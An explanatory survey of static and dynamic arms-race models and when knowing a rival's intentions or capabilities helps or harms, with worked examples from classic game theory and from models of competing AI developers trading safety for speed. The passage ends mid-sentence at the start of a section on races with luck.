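# Monitoring and information about rivals in static and dynamic arms-race models

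## What are static and dynamic arms-race models, and what can a state know about its rival?

An arms race is a lasting competition between hostile powers to acquire military capability. The term dates from the nineteenth century, and many people came to see the arms race before 1914 as a cause of the First World War (Smith, *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, 2020). Researchers have modelled arms races mathematically since that war, and some now apply similar tools to governments and companies competing to build advanced AI.

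Arms-race models differ on whether it helps to know what a rival is doing. In some, extra knowledge makes the outcome worse for everyone, while in others restraint depends on it. Part of the difference comes from timing. In a static, or one-shot, model, each side chooses once, so neither can respond later to what the other did. In a dynamic model, the sides choose over time, either by playing the same game repeatedly or by building up stocks of arms or capability.

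### A race run once

The usual static model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to race or to hold back, and neither sees the other's decision before making its own. The table gives the payoffs, with A's listed first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers match an example in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a survey that accompanied that year's economics prize. Four letters will stand for them: T = 3 for advancing alone, C = 2 for mutual restraint, R = 1 for mutual racing and S = 0 for restraint while the rival advances. (Many texts use the letters differently. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, R is the reward for mutual cooperation and P the punishment for mutual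 defection.)

If B shows restraint, A gets 3 by racing and 2 by restraint. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraint. A gets more by racing in either case, and so does B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both showed restraint.

Mutual racing is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium because either side would gain by breaking it. Aumann (2005) notes in his prize lecture, *War and Peace*, that players can still reach such outcomes by contract if a court will enforce it. States have no such court above them, which is one reason the game became the standard model of their rivalry. *Why Does the Folk Theorem Do Not Seem to Work* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023) calls a one-shot security competition with this structure the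 canonical model in international relations.

Learning B's choice in advance would not help A in this game, because A would race whatever B chose. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to artificial superintelligence, makes a related distinction between commitment and verification, because verification does not change the payoffs and each player would still defect if the other did. Information can help only in a different game or if there is another round.

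### The same race repeated

A and B now play the same game every period, with no known last period. Each side weighs the future by a discount factor δ, the value of next period's payoff relative to this period's, which lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.8, a payoff of 2 next period is worth 1.6 today, and the same payoff one period after that is worth 1.28.

Assume perfect monitoring as well, so that each side sees the other's past actions at once and without error. Both sides can then adopt a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger: hold back until someone violates, then race for ever after. If both follow it, each collects C in every period, and the whole stream is worth

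C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ).

A side that cheats collects T once. From the next period on it faces a rival that races, and the best it can get is R each time, so cheating is worth

T + δR / (1 − δ).

Restraint holds if the first stream is worth at least as much as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) turns the condition into C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

With payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is 1/2. At δ = 0.8, restraint is worth 10 and cheating 7. At δ = 0.3, restraint is worth about 2.9 and cheating about 3.4, so an agreement between such impatient states would collapse at once. The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating. The formula omits S, the victim's loss, because it covers only the payoffs of the state deciding whether to cheat, and this omission is harmless only if the victim survives to retaliate.

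A threat also has to be believable. Aumann illustrates this with a game between Rowena and Colin. Rowena can split money evenly, 10 each, or greedily, taking 100 and leaving Colin 1. Colin can accept the split or cancel it, in which case both get nothing. If they play every year, Colin can threaten to cancel forever after a single greedy split, and a patient Rowena will then split evenly. (T = 100, C = 10 and R = 0 give a threshold of 0.9, which agrees with Aumann's remark that cooperation fails once a dollar next year is worth less than 90 cents today.) This is a Nash equilibrium, but the threat is hard to believe, because if Rowena were greedy anyway, Colin would lose money every year by carrying it out and gain nothing in return.

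Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such bluffs. It requires the strategies to be best replies to each other from every point the game could reach, including points after a violation. Grim trigger meets this requirement in the prisoner's dilemma. Once each side expects the other to race, racing is its own best reply, so neither side needs any other reason to carry out the punishment.

Repetition makes restraint possible but not inevitable, because racing in every period is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. Folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs in which each gets more than it could guarantee itself alone, which is 1 in this example. In the historical record, Caro-Burnett and his co-authors see cycles of peace, arms races and open conflict, and very little lasting disarmed peace.

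### When arms accumulate

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every period begins with the same payoff table, whatever the two sides built the year before, which is odd for a model of arming. The lecture notes in MIT's *Repeated Games* (2024) separate repeated games from stochastic games, where the players' actions change some state variable that carries over and alters later payoffs. A stockpile is such a variable, because missiles last from one period to the next.

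The earliest well-known model of arms races tracks stockpiles but contains no decisions. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to put the causes of war into equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. With x and y for the arms of the two countries, he wrote

dx/dt = ky − ax + g
dy/dt = lx − by + h

Each country's rate of arming rises with the other's stock of arms (coefficients k and l), falls with the burden of its own (a and b), and includes a constant for standing grievances (g and h). If the burdens outweigh the reactions, so that ab is greater than kl, the two stocks settle at fixed levels. For instance, with k = l = 1, a = b = 2 and g = h = 1, both settle at 1. If k and l are raised to 3, both stocks grow without limit.

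Richardson said that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The countries in them have no aims and weigh no alternatives. They react to each other's stocks, so the model assumes that each can see what the other has. Because the model contains no payoffs, nobody can use it to work out the value of this information. According to Smith, most surveys find only limited evidence of stable equations of this type in data on military spending. Later models let countries choose, and some compare sides that commit to a path of arming in advance (open-loop play) with sides that adjust to the stocks they observe (feedback play).

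The logic of grim trigger can also fail when arms accumulate. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models two states that decide each period whether to build one unit of arms and then, after seeing what the other built, whether to attack. An attacker wins if it has at least m times as many units as the defender, and the loser is permanently eliminated. If the states are patient and value conquest enough relative to the cost of arms, both build until one extra unit would no longer be enough to win. That level is the smallest whole number greater than 1/(m − 1), so they stop at one unit each when m = 3 and at three each when m = 1.5. In the second case, two units each would not be enough to prevent an attack, because one more unit would give a state a 3-to-2 advantage, just enough to win.

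No agreement can hold the two states below that level, however patient they are, because in this model a state that holds back is eliminated and can't retaliate. The result depends on that harsh assumption. If a lead brings something short of conquest, the threat to resume arming still deters to some extent. Fearon suggests that arms control may be partly about agreeing on monitoring arrangements, which limit how far a state can break out (build a secret or sudden lead) before the other notices.

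### What there is to know

"Knowing what the rival is up to" can mean three different things, and the models differ in which of them they supply.

Intentions are what the rival wants and what it plans to do. Knowing them doesn't help a player in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, as the spy example showed, but it can help in the stag hunt, where each side likes mutual restraint best and arms only out of fear that the other will. The Academy gives an example with payoffs of 4 each for mutual peace, 2 each for mutual war, 3 for attacking a peaceful rival and 0 for being the peaceful victim. If p is the chance that the rival chooses peace, the expected payoff is 4p from peace and 3p + 2(1 − p) from war, so peace is better only when p exceeds two thirds. Information about the rival's plans can therefore change a state's choice even though each side moves only once.

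Capability means the rival's strength, such as the size of its arsenal or how close its laboratories are to a breakthrough. It does not affect a state's choice when the payoffs are fixed and known, as in the table above, but it does when the best move depends on who is ahead and by how much. This can happen even in a static race, since a side may learn its rival's strength before making its only choice. States have reason to hide such facts. During the Cold War, Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns studied arms-control negotiations in which a country might not know the size of another's arsenal or how the other ranked the possible agreements. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, one puzzle was whether a side with private information should use it now, even though doing so would reveal it to the other side.

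A rival's past actions can influence a state's decision only if the state still has a decision to make. Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that in an earlier static model of AI developers who trade safety for speed, everyone moves once, so the developers cannot observe and respond to each other. Static models in which knowledge does harm are therefore typically about knowledge of a rival's capability or intentions, and their results do not automatically apply to inspectors who report on past actions.

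Whether a later move exists depends partly on how a bargain is designed. Thomas Schelling proposed splitting one large bargain into consecutive parts, so that each side can check on the other before the next step and loses little if cheated. It also depends on how badly a state would suffer if cheated. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state able to absorb the loss can wait to see what the other does and then respond, which turns a simultaneous game into a sequential one. Americans disagreed about whether their country could absorb such a loss when they debated a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would mean near-certain catastrophe.

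### How monitoring varies

Monitoring covers any means by which one side learns what the other has done, from satellites to inspectors. Verification is monitoring used to judge whether a party is keeping a particular agreement. Neither reveals a rival's intentions, and Jervis cautions that even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that a rival will not turn aggressive later, though it can give warning.

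Real monitoring is imperfect and may miss violations or raise false alarms. Under public monitoring, both sides see the same imperfect signal, while under private monitoring each sees its own and cannot be sure what the other saw. A laboratory experiment, *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma under perfect, public and private monitoring. They sustained cooperation under all three, though with different strategies.

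Monitoring may also be slow. Fearon represents this delay through the length of a period. If a state cannot observe or respond to its rival's actions for a time Δ, then each period lasts Δ and the discount factor is δ = e^(−rΔ), where r is the rate at which the state discounts the future. Slower monitoring thus lowers δ and makes the grim-trigger condition harder to meet. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a dynamic model of an AI race, includes a different lag, between when a firm develops internal capabilities and when they become observable.

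Monitoring has drawbacks besides its expense, and these are often larger. *The Manhattan Trap* takes up the political scientists Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control needs enough transparency to assure compliance but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. The properties of monitoring also interact with patience and the payoffs. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, treats their joint effect as a question that the folk theorems leave open, since those theorems hold monitoring and payoffs fixed while letting the discount factor δ approach 1.

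### Comparing outcomes

Welfare is the sum of the racing parties' payoffs. In the table, it is 4 when both sides show restraint, 3 when only one advances and 2 when both race. It excludes harm to third countries, although such harm is a common objection to arms races.

For races that run over time, multiplying a state's discounted total payoff by (1 − δ) gives its average payoff per period, which is on the same scale as a one-shot payoff. Permanent restraint then yields 2 for each side at any δ. In Fearon's model, a state with an income of 1 per period, a building cost of 0.5 and δ = 0.9 averages 0.95 if the race stops after one unit and about 0.86 if it stops after three. It would average 1 if nobody had to arm. These averages can be compared within a model, with and without some piece of information, but not between models, because each author sets the units.

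The sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. The order T > C > R > S is enough to make both sides race if the game is played once, but the threshold for δ and the welfare totals depend on the numbers. Losses from a shared disaster can also change the order, which makes it a different game. Suppose that mutual racing carried a one-in-ten chance of an accident that reduced each side's payoff by 20. R would fall from 1 to −1, below S, and holding back would become the better reply to a rival that races. The game would then be Chicken, in which a state would gain by convincing its rival that it was certain to race.

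## In a race run once, what is it worth to know a rival's intentions?

A state can gain from knowing its rival's plans in a stag hunt but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models states that may be in either position and cannot tell which one their rival is in.

Two states decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Building costs c. A state that builds alone gains an advantage worth m, and a state that holds back while its rival builds loses d.

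| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **State builds** | −c | m − c |
| **State holds back** | −d | 0 |

Let m = 1 and d = 10. For a state with a building cost of 5, mutual restraint is worth 0, building alone −4, mutual building −5 and falling behind −10. These are stag hunt payoffs, so the state does best by matching its rival. For a state with a building cost of 0.5, the payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. Building alone is worth 0.5, which beats mutual restraint, so the state will build even against an unarmed rival.

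Now suppose the rival is equally likely to build or to hold back. The state with a cost of 5 expects −4.5 from building and −5 from restraint, so it builds. If it could learn the rival's choice first, it would copy that choice and get −2.5 on average, so the information is worth 2. For the state with a cost of 0.5, the information is worth nothing.

This calculation assumes the rival's choice is fixed and a spy can discover it, but that choice depends on the rival's own guess about what the first state will do.

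### How fear spreads

In the model, each state knows its own cost of arming but only the range of costs its rival might have. This cost can include anything, monetary or not, that makes a leader more or less willing to arm, such as the prestige of a new weapon or other uses for the funds, so it serves as a measure of intentions.

A state that expects its rival to build with probability p does better by building if its own cost is below (1 − p)m + pd, which here is 1 + 9p. Let costs be uniform between 0 and 8. States with costs below 1, an eighth of the total, build whatever they expect. Everyone knows this, so everyone puts p at 1/8 or more, and at that level any state with a cost below 2.1 builds as well. In general, if all states with costs up to x build, then p = x/8 and the cutoff moves to

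x → 1 + 9x/8.

The cutoff starts at zero, rises to 1, 2.1, 3.4, 4.8 and 6.4, and then passes 8, the top of the range. Every state builds, although seven in eight would not have armed against an unarmed rival. Each pays 4 on average and gains no advantage.

A smaller temptation does not prevent this. With m = 0.01, only one state in 800 would build against an unarmed rival, but the cutoff still passes 8, after 24 rounds instead of six. The outcome depends on how common the slightly less aggressive states are. If F(c) is the share of states with costs below c, fear spreads to every state when F(c)d ≥ c at every cost, which Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. The left side is the loss a state expects from restraint if all states with lower costs build, and the right side is its own cost of building.

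The condition fails when low-cost states are rare enough. If each side were 95 percent sure that the other's cost was close to 5, it would expect to lose at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 by holding back, and a state with a cost near 5 could accept that loss. So a state can hold back without knowing its rival's intentions exactly.

Jervis had attributed such spirals partly to leaders' failure to understand them, but in this model leaders arm even though they understand the situation perfectly. In *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011), Baliga and Sjöström later connected the mechanism to Hobbes's claim that "diffidence", or fear, makes men attack for safety.

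### If both sides could see the costs

If both costs became public before the states chose, mutual restraint would be an equilibrium whenever both costs were at least 1, as they are in (7/8)², or about 77 percent, of pairs. In the other pairs, at least one state wants to build whatever its rival does, and both end up building. If states choose restraint wherever it is an equilibrium, their average combined loss falls from 8 to about 1.1, and no type of state is worse off than before. However, mutual building also remains an equilibrium, so making the costs public does not guarantee restraint.

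Making even one state's cost public would help. If that cost is at least 2.1, the state can hold back despite a one-in-eight chance that its rival is an aggressor. The rival, knowing this, also holds back unless its own cost is below 1. Both hold back in about 64 percent of pairs. A state can therefore benefit from revealing its own cost even if it learns nothing about its rival, as long as the rival believes what it sees.

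### Why a rival might believe talk

No inspector can measure how much a leader wants a weapon, so states often have to rely on what they tell each other. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it binds nobody and sending it doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff. A treaty that no court can enforce is cheap talk in this sense. Aumann argued in 1990 that talk is especially unreliable in a stag hunt, because each player wants the other to hold back, regardless of what it plans to do itself. If every state truthfully announced whether it was peaceful or aggressive, the aggressive ones would start claiming to be peaceful.

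Baliga and Sjöström found a way around this, in which the states in the middle are the ones that talk tough. With m = 0.1, and d and the range of costs as before, the equilibrium works as follows:

- States with costs below 1.2 (15 percent of them) say "Dove" and then build.
- States with costs from 1.2 to 1.7 (7 percent) say "Hawk".
- States with costs above 1.7 (78 percent) say "Dove" and hold back if the other side says "Dove" too.

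If both say "Hawk", both hold back, because the message reveals that neither is among the most aggressive. If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both build. The table shows what three states expect from each message.

| Cost of building | Expected payoff from "Hawk" | Expected payoff from "Dove" | Payoff without talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.47 | **−0.42** | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | **−1.40** | −1.42 | −1.5 |
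| 5 | −4.67 | **−1.82** | −5 |

The aggressive state lies and says "Dove" because it wants an unarmed rival. The peaceful state says "Dove" because "Hawk" would nearly always start a race. The state in between says "Hawk" because it cares most about avoiding a mismatch, and afterwards it always knows what its rival will do. Its payoff is only slightly higher than if it said "Dove" (−1.40 against −1.42), but that is enough to keep these states out of the group that says "Dove". Their absence breaks the chain of slightly less aggressive states through which fear would otherwise spread.

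Both states hold back in about 62 percent of pairs, compared with none when they cannot talk. With m = 0.01 the figure is 85 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as m approaches zero. The drawback is that peaceful states sometimes trust a liar. In the example, a state that truthfully says "Dove" has a 15 percent chance of losing 10. Baliga and Sjöström show that no cheap-talk equilibrium can prevent races without exposing some peaceful states to this risk.

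The temptation m has to be small because it is what a state gains by lying. As m grows, more states say "Dove" and build, until the message no longer reassures anyone. Li and Wang (2013), in *Computing Equilibria of Semi-algebraic Economies Using Triangular Decomposition and Real Solution*, worked out exactly when the equilibrium exists if costs are uniform. On the scale used here, m must be below about 0.61. Such messages would therefore fail in the earlier example with m = 1, where most pairs could have held back if costs had been public. When m is small, there are exactly two equilibria of this form, and in the worse one both states hold back only about half the time.

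Baliga and Sjöström see all three strategies in history. Churchill's 1913 proposal for a naval holiday was a sincere dove's offer, to which Germany responded hawkishly. Hitler played the insincere dove in the 1935 naval accord, and Reagan talked like a hawk before concluding arms-control agreements. These cases illustrate the strategies but do not test the model, because a historian who knows the outcome can easily sort leaders into types.

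### When better intelligence does harm

Spying can reveal information that a rival would not volunteer in talks. Balsgaard (2016), in *Arms Races and War*, a University of Copenhagen thesis, reports work with Thomas Jensen on a model of spying in which one state makes a demand after receiving a noisy signal of how willing the other is to fight. Perfect information brings peace, because the first state then avoids any demand that the other would fight over. Improving an imperfect signal, however, does not necessarily reduce the chance of war and sometimes raises it.

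A simpler example shows how this can happen. A state can demand half of a disputed territory, which any rival will concede, or 80 percent, which a weak rival will concede but a strong one will fight over. War with a strong rival is worth as much to the state as 30 percent of the territory, so the larger demand is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival is weak exceeds 40 percent. Suppose that 30 percent of rivals are weak. A state without spies demands half, and there is no war. If it has spies who are right 70 percent of the time, a report of weakness raises the chance that the rival is weak to 50 percent, so the state demands more, and war follows in 21 percent of cases. War follows in 7 percent of cases if the spies are right 90 percent of the time, and never if they are always right. On average, the state is better off with spies, but its rivals are not.

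Secrecy about weapons can also keep the peace. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, modelled a big power deciding whether to attack a small one that may have armed in secret. In their model, inspections are always accurate and cost almost nothing, but the small power can refuse them. A hawkish leader of the big power attacks regardless, a dovish one never does, and an opportunist attacks if the small power turns out to be unarmed. With full disclosure, an unarmed small power invites attack by opportunists, so it tries to arm. Uncertainty about its weapons deters some opportunists, so it has less need to arm.

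In one numerical case, the chance that the big power faces an armed rival is 50 percent under full disclosure and 20 percent under ambiguity. A weapons programme succeeds half the time. The small power always starts one under full disclosure, but under ambiguity an ordinary small power, meaning one of the nine in ten that would not pass weapons to terrorists, does so only a third of the time. Every type of leader in the big power does better under ambiguity, and so does an ordinary small power. The case assumes that 40 percent of the big power's possible leaders are doves, 52 percent opportunists and 8 percent hawks. The big power's gain from attacking is uniformly distributed between −2 and 3, and attacking an armed rival lowers its payoff by 4. Tolerating an armed rival lowers its payoff by 1 if the rival is ordinary and by 5 if the rival might pass weapons to terrorists. The programme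 lowers the small power's payoff by 2.34, and an attack lowers it by 10 if the small power is unarmed and by 1 if it is armed.

Inspections do harm here because the big power cannot promise to leave the small one alone if inspectors find nothing. This result holds only for some weapon costs. If weapons are cheap, ambiguity barely discourages the small power from arming, and some opportunists would rather have the inspections. If weapons are so expensive that an ordinary small power would not arm even under inspection, the big power should insist on full inspections. The paper's example is Saddam Hussein, who refused to dispel doubts about his weapons because he thought the truth would embolden his enemies. The doubt did not deter the United States, which invaded in 2003.

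Ambiguity is harder to judge when a country faces two adversaries, one that would attack if the country were weak and another that would strike first if it were growing strong. According to *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, whether the country can remain ambiguous about its military capacity in equilibrium depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is.

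### The same fear in a repeated race

In the 2004 model, a state that arms need not worry about provoking its rival, because the rival has already chosen. Balsgaard adds this worry by repeating the game every period. He assumes that costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and that 0 < m < d < 1. Because d is now below the highest possible cost, the model also includes pacifists, states with costs above d that never build, even against an armed rival.

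In the equilibrium he studies, only states with costs below some cutoff build in the first period. If neither state builds, both continue to hold back. Once either builds, every state except the pacifists builds in every later period. This is a version of grim trigger, and it requires each state to see what the other did.

The cutoff is below m if the discount factor δ exceeds 1/2. To see why, suppose that a state's cost is exactly m and that all states with lower costs build. With probability m it faces one of them, and having built saves it d − m. With probability d − m it faces a rival that would have held back but will now retaliate. In that case building gains it nothing today, since m − c is zero, and costs it m in every later period, which has a present value of mδ/(1 − δ). The expected saving from not being left behind is therefore m(d − m), and the expected loss from starting a race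 is that amount multiplied by δ/(1 − δ). The two are equal at δ = 1/2, and at higher δ the loss is larger, so the state does better by not building.

With m = 0.2, d = 0.8 and δ = 0.9, half of all states build if they play once, but only 6 percent build in the first period of the repeated game. The share of pairs in which both states hold back rises from 25 to 88 percent. Most of the states that would have liked to arm alone hold back when the game is repeated.

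Pacifists have opposite effects in the two games. If d falls to 0.6, doubling the pacifists' share to 40 percent, the share of states that build in the one-shot game drops from 50 to 33 percent, because states have less to fear. In the repeated game, the share that builds rises from 6 to 11 percent, because an aggressor is less likely to face retaliation. Balsgaard concludes that a country should make any promise to forgo nuclear weapons conditional on what others do.

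Knowing a rival's intentions can do harm in the repeated game. An aggressive state with a cost of, say, 0.1 holds back when it meets a pacifist, because it cannot rule out retaliation. If it knew the rival was a pacifist, it would arm at once. Balsgaard also suggests that fear of starting a race explains why nuclear weapons spread slowly. Forecasters in the 1960s expected 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the end of the 1970s, but there were nine in 2015. Other researchers credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty or domestic politics, and he does not test his explanation against theirs.

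### Showing that one would not abuse a lead

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a state that wants its rival to know its intentions. They imagine that the United States is about to gain a lead in AI so large that it could threaten other countries' survival. They doubt that such a lead is possible, but fear of one might lead a rival to start a preventive war. They ask whether the United States could convince the rival that it would not abuse its lead.

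In their game, the leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to go to war. If there is no war, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to use it against the rival. In an illustrative case, peace gives both sides a payoff of 0 and war gives each −30. If the leader uses its advantage against the rival, the rival gets −200, an aggressive leader gets 100, and a restrained leader gets 0. Without a convincing signal, the rival goes to war if it thinks the chance of the leader doing this is above 30/200, or 15 percent.

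Cheap talk fails here because both types of leader want to avoid war, and neither gains by sounding tough. Patell and Guest therefore examine four kinds of costly signal.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Can it prevent war by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it abuses its lead | Yes, if the penalty is at least the gain from abuse |
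| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund for restraint | Yes, on the same condition |

A restrained leader cannot show its restraint by burning money, because an aggressive leader has more to gain from avoiding war. The aggressive leader would burn up to 130 to pass as restrained, since it gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 30 in a war if it is exposed. A restrained leader would burn no more than 30, its loss from war. Any amount large enough to stop the aggressive leader from imitating is therefore more than the restrained leader would burn.

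A penalty for breaking a promise can work without revealing the leader's type. If the penalty for abuse is 100 or more, both types make the promise and keep it, so the rival no longer needs to know which type it faces. A leader that keeps its word incurs no penalty, so the difficulty is arranging one that is large enough. Damage to the leader's reputation would probably be too small, since American voters may not punish a broken promise to an adversary and other countries would have lost much of their leverage.

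Patell and Guest suggest placing assets in escrow, for instance by housing AI chips in a country that could destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But assets that seem valuable today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer, and an aggressive leader might take them back by force. They think such schemes are far from anything policymakers would now consider.

They also worry that intentions may change, because a restrained government can lose an election or grow ambitious as it gains power. In their formal version, the rival refrains from war only if the chance of such a change is at most the cost of war divided by the loss from abuse, again 15 percent in the example. This calculation fits poorly with their result on tied hands, because a penalty that stops an aggressive leader would also stop a restrained leader who later became aggressive. The worry is more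 serious when reassurance rests on the rival's opinion of the current government, or when the gains from abuse could outgrow the penalty.

A rival is easier to reassure if it doubts that the leader will gain an advantage at all. If it saw only a 30 percent chance that the advantage would materialise, it could tolerate up to a 50 percent chance that the leader would abuse it. Patell and Guest consider such uncertainty more realistic than certainty about both the advantage and its abuse, and they think that several modest measures together might then be enough to prevent war.

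## When does knowing a rival's capability make a technology race more dangerous?

Uncertainty about a rival's capability can make a race safer, at least in the best-known model of a race to build AI, although uncertainty about a rival's intentions can start an arms race that neither side wants. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that teams take the fewest risks when none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. Later critics attributed much of this result to the assumption that even the slightest lead decides the race.

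### Trading safety for speed

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability x uniformly at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, x − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model as a static game, points out that these payoffs make a disaster equally bad for everyone. For a given number of teams and level of enmity, total welfare is then proportional to the chance of avoiding disaster, so the safest state of knowledge also gives the teams the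 highest total welfare.

The size of μ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which outweighs any difference in capability if μ is 0.1 but rarely changes the winner if μ is 10.

### Three states of knowledge

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability. All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than a rival's winning, so it gains εse/μ. But its AI is now more likely to fail in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The two balance when

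s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each chooses 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. For two teams at full enmity this is x/2. Weak teams gamble because they would otherwise probably lose, and stronger teams cut safety too in order to stay ahead of them. In the example, even the strongest possible team chooses only 0.5, the same as a team that knows nothing, and all others choose less. The risk rises to 67 percent.

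If every team knows every capability, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage over the runner-up, Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake it only by going below s − Δ, whereas it gets (1 − e)s by letting the leader win. It has no reason to overtake if s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, so the leader can afford

s = Δ/e,

up to full safety. At full enmity, the runner-up drops all its precautions and the leader keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. A lead of 0.1 leaves a 90 percent risk of disaster, and a lead of 0.8 leaves 20 percent.

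Averaging over all the capabilities that teams might draw gives the overall risks. In the table, k stands for en − e + 1.

| Who knows what | Risk when μ is small | Risk when μ is large |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 1 − μ/(en), if μ < en | 0 |
| Each team knows its own | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k), if μ < k | kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| All teams know all | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), if μ < e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

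Armstrong and colleagues plot these risks for two and five teams at enmities of 1 and 0.5. Their formulas give the following values.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
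| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. But once teams know their own, learning their rivals' does not always add danger. When μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, the race is safer if all capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own. The abstract's claim that danger rises with everything the teams learn is therefore too broad, and the paper's text recommends sharing information when capability matters little and enmity is low.

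Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they make it less dangerous when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

Bostrom calls true information whose spread can cause harm an "information hazard". The hazard here is collective, because the harm comes from all teams learning about capability and each expecting the others to act on what they know. A team that secretly learned its own capability could ignore the knowledge, so it would have no reason to refuse it. Armstrong and his co-authors thought that AI research in 2013 was close to complete ignorance, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

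### Far apart or neck and neck

Knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the rival is. In one example, two teams are at full enmity with μ = 1, and the stronger team has a capability of 0.9. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.45, and the risk is 55 percent whatever the rival's capability. If it learns that the rival is at 0.1, it can choose more safety, and the risk falls to 20 percent. If it learns that the rival is at 0.8, the risk rises to 90 percent.

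Over all possible pairs the two effects cancel exactly, so the first row of the table shows 67 percent twice. They no longer cancel when μ = 4. Three in four winners would then take no risks if they knew only their own strength, so learning that a rival is far behind cannot make them any safer, but learning that one is close still leads them to cut safety.

In general, high risk under private information requires every team to be weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/μⁿ. Under public information, it requires only the second-place team to be close behind the leader, and the chance of that falls as 1/μ. Because the second chance falls more slowly, public information becomes the worst state as μ grows.

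### The cliff

The figure of 90 percent depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. Suppose two equally capable teams both have a safety level of 0.5 and one cuts it to 0.49. Its chance of building a working AI if it wins falls by 2 percent, but its chance of winning rises from 50 to 100 percent. The other team then has the same reason to go lower, and the cuts continue until neither team has any safety left.

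A 2018 blog post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, describes this jump as a cliff in the payoffs. It derives that a player should move resources from safety to speed when the proportional fall in its chance of a safe AI, divided by the proportional rise in its chance of winning, is smaller than its proportional loss if the rival wins. In the example, the ratio is 0.02 and the loss from a rival's win is 1, so the team gains by cutting safety. If the same cut had raised its chance of winning only from 50 to 51 percent, the ratio would be 1 and the team would gain nothing.

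A team that doesn't know its rival's capability can't tell whether a small cut in safety would put it ahead, so its estimated chance of winning changes gradually with its safety level instead of jumping suddenly. A commenter on the post argues that such jumps mostly don't exist in real races, since nobody can be sure who will win and a company that comes second may still capture much of the value. If so, extra information about rivals would do less harm than the model implies.

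### Races in which luck matters

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced the cliff with a slope. Two states trade safety for speed as before, and each has a performance k = x − s, but the stronger performer is only more likely to win:

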